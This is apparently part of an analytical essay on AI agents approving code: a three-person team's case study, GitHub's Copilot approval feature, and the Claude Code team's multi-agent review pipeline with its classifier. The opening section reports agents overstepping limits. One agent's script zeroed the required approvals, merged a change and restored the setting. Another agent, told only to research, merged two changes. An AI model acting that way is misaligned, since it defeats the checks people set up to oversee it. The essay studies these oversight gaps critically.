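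Manji notes that in some of the 71 approvals an agent reviewed the code and decided, while in others it only passed on Manji's decision. Nobody recorded which was which, so it is unknown how many lacked human judgement. The other 192 approvals came from the two engineers' accounts, but one of the engineers also used agents to read changes and draft reviews.

The agents could also change the rules meant to constrain them. On 29 September, before the stricter period began, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. On another occasion, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two changes. The agents could do this because the accounts they worked through had the necessary permissions.

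Both engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the code they were reading. One found that a test that had passed in the automatic checks failed in three of five runs on a local machine. Rereading the change after the checks had passed added little. Two answers from people who report to Manji are weak evidence, but they fit the argument about shared blind spots, because new evidence can expose a mistake that another reading would miss.

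Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals towards the requirement, and letting only people change the protection settings. Bashi had not yet done any of this three days after the study ended. The study is a single case from a team of three that includes Manji, who directed many of the agents.

According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can now let its AI assistant, Copilot, approve code changes. Copilot's approval then counts towards the number the project requires, so a project that requires one approval could merge a change that no person has approved. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Every Copilot review also includes an assessment of whether the change looks ready, but this assessment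 alone doesn't count towards a merge. The feature was in public preview when it launched in September.

GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes updates from November that address two of the problems above. Copilot's reviews now carry a label that lets other software identify who submitted them. Reviews at the "Balanced" effort setting use three reviewer models, and another model combines their findings. How much the extra models help will depend on how different their mistakes are.

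### The strongest case for automatic approval

The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets software do most of the approving, but it doesn't rely on a single score. In October, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, described the process with two colleagues:

1. Before a pull request exists, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context.
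2. Automatic tests run on the pull request, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs, and other agents vote on each finding.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk and asks for approval from nobody, one person or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
6. The tests run again with the change applied to the latest version of the code.
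7. Anthropic's employees use the new version before it goes out gradually to everyone else. The team can switch off a faulty feature or revert the change.

From June to September 2026, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The team aims to merge most changes with at most one person involved, and that person can be the author.

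This design avoids some of the failures of a single score. A clean security review can't make up for a failed test, because each can block the merge separately. The checks also use different kinds of evidence. Four checks that each miss half of the bad patches would together let through about 6% of them if their mistakes were independent, but half if they all missed the same patches. Tests and real use should at least make different mistakes from a model reading code.

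The AI layers may be less independent than they look because, as paddo points out, every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude also writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. Claude presumably writes many of the tests too. But the team turns past incidents into test cases for its reviewer and keeps changes to the reviewer only if they improve the results, which is more than many teams do.

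Wang argues that asking whether a person read the code is a crude way to find out what could go wrong with it. The survey partly supports this, because many human reviewers don't follow every detail. A fair comparison would therefore be with the hurried reviews people actually do, and the automated process might well do better.

The published figures don't settle this, because there was no control group. The models may have improved over those months, or the changes may have become smaller or safer, and either could have lowered the revert rate by itself. The number of reverts can also rise while their share falls. If a team went from 1,000 merges with 5% reverted to 2,000 with 3% reverted, the share would fall by 40%, but the number of reverts would rise from 50 to 60.

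Reverts also include only the faults that someone noticed and chose to undo. The figure would miss bugs that the team fixed with a further change and bugs that nobody had found yet. The account comes from a company describing its own product, and Anthropic has since started selling a related one. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, reports that Anthropic launched a set of agents in November to review pull requests.

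The process still relies on an automated score, because the classifier decides whether a person looks at a change at all. If 50 of 1,000 changes are risky and the classifier recognises 90% of those 50, five risky changes would go in without human approval. To limit this danger, the team requires human approval for changes to certain files, whatever the classifier decides. Paddo lists these as billing, the program that installs updates and the settings for the automatic tests. The rule makes particular sense for the updater, because a fault there could stop the team from sending out a repair.

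Rollback limits the damage from mistakes, but it can't undo a data leak. Someone also has to understand the code well enough to see what went wrong. Wang notes that review is also meant to spread this understanding through the team. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete picture of its code in mind. That was already true of many large projects, but it could become a bigger problem as people read less of each change.

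The team could test its process directly by having a person also review a random sample of the changes the classifier clears, and recording how often that person finds something serious. It would then know how many faults it accepts in exchange for the reviewing time it saves.
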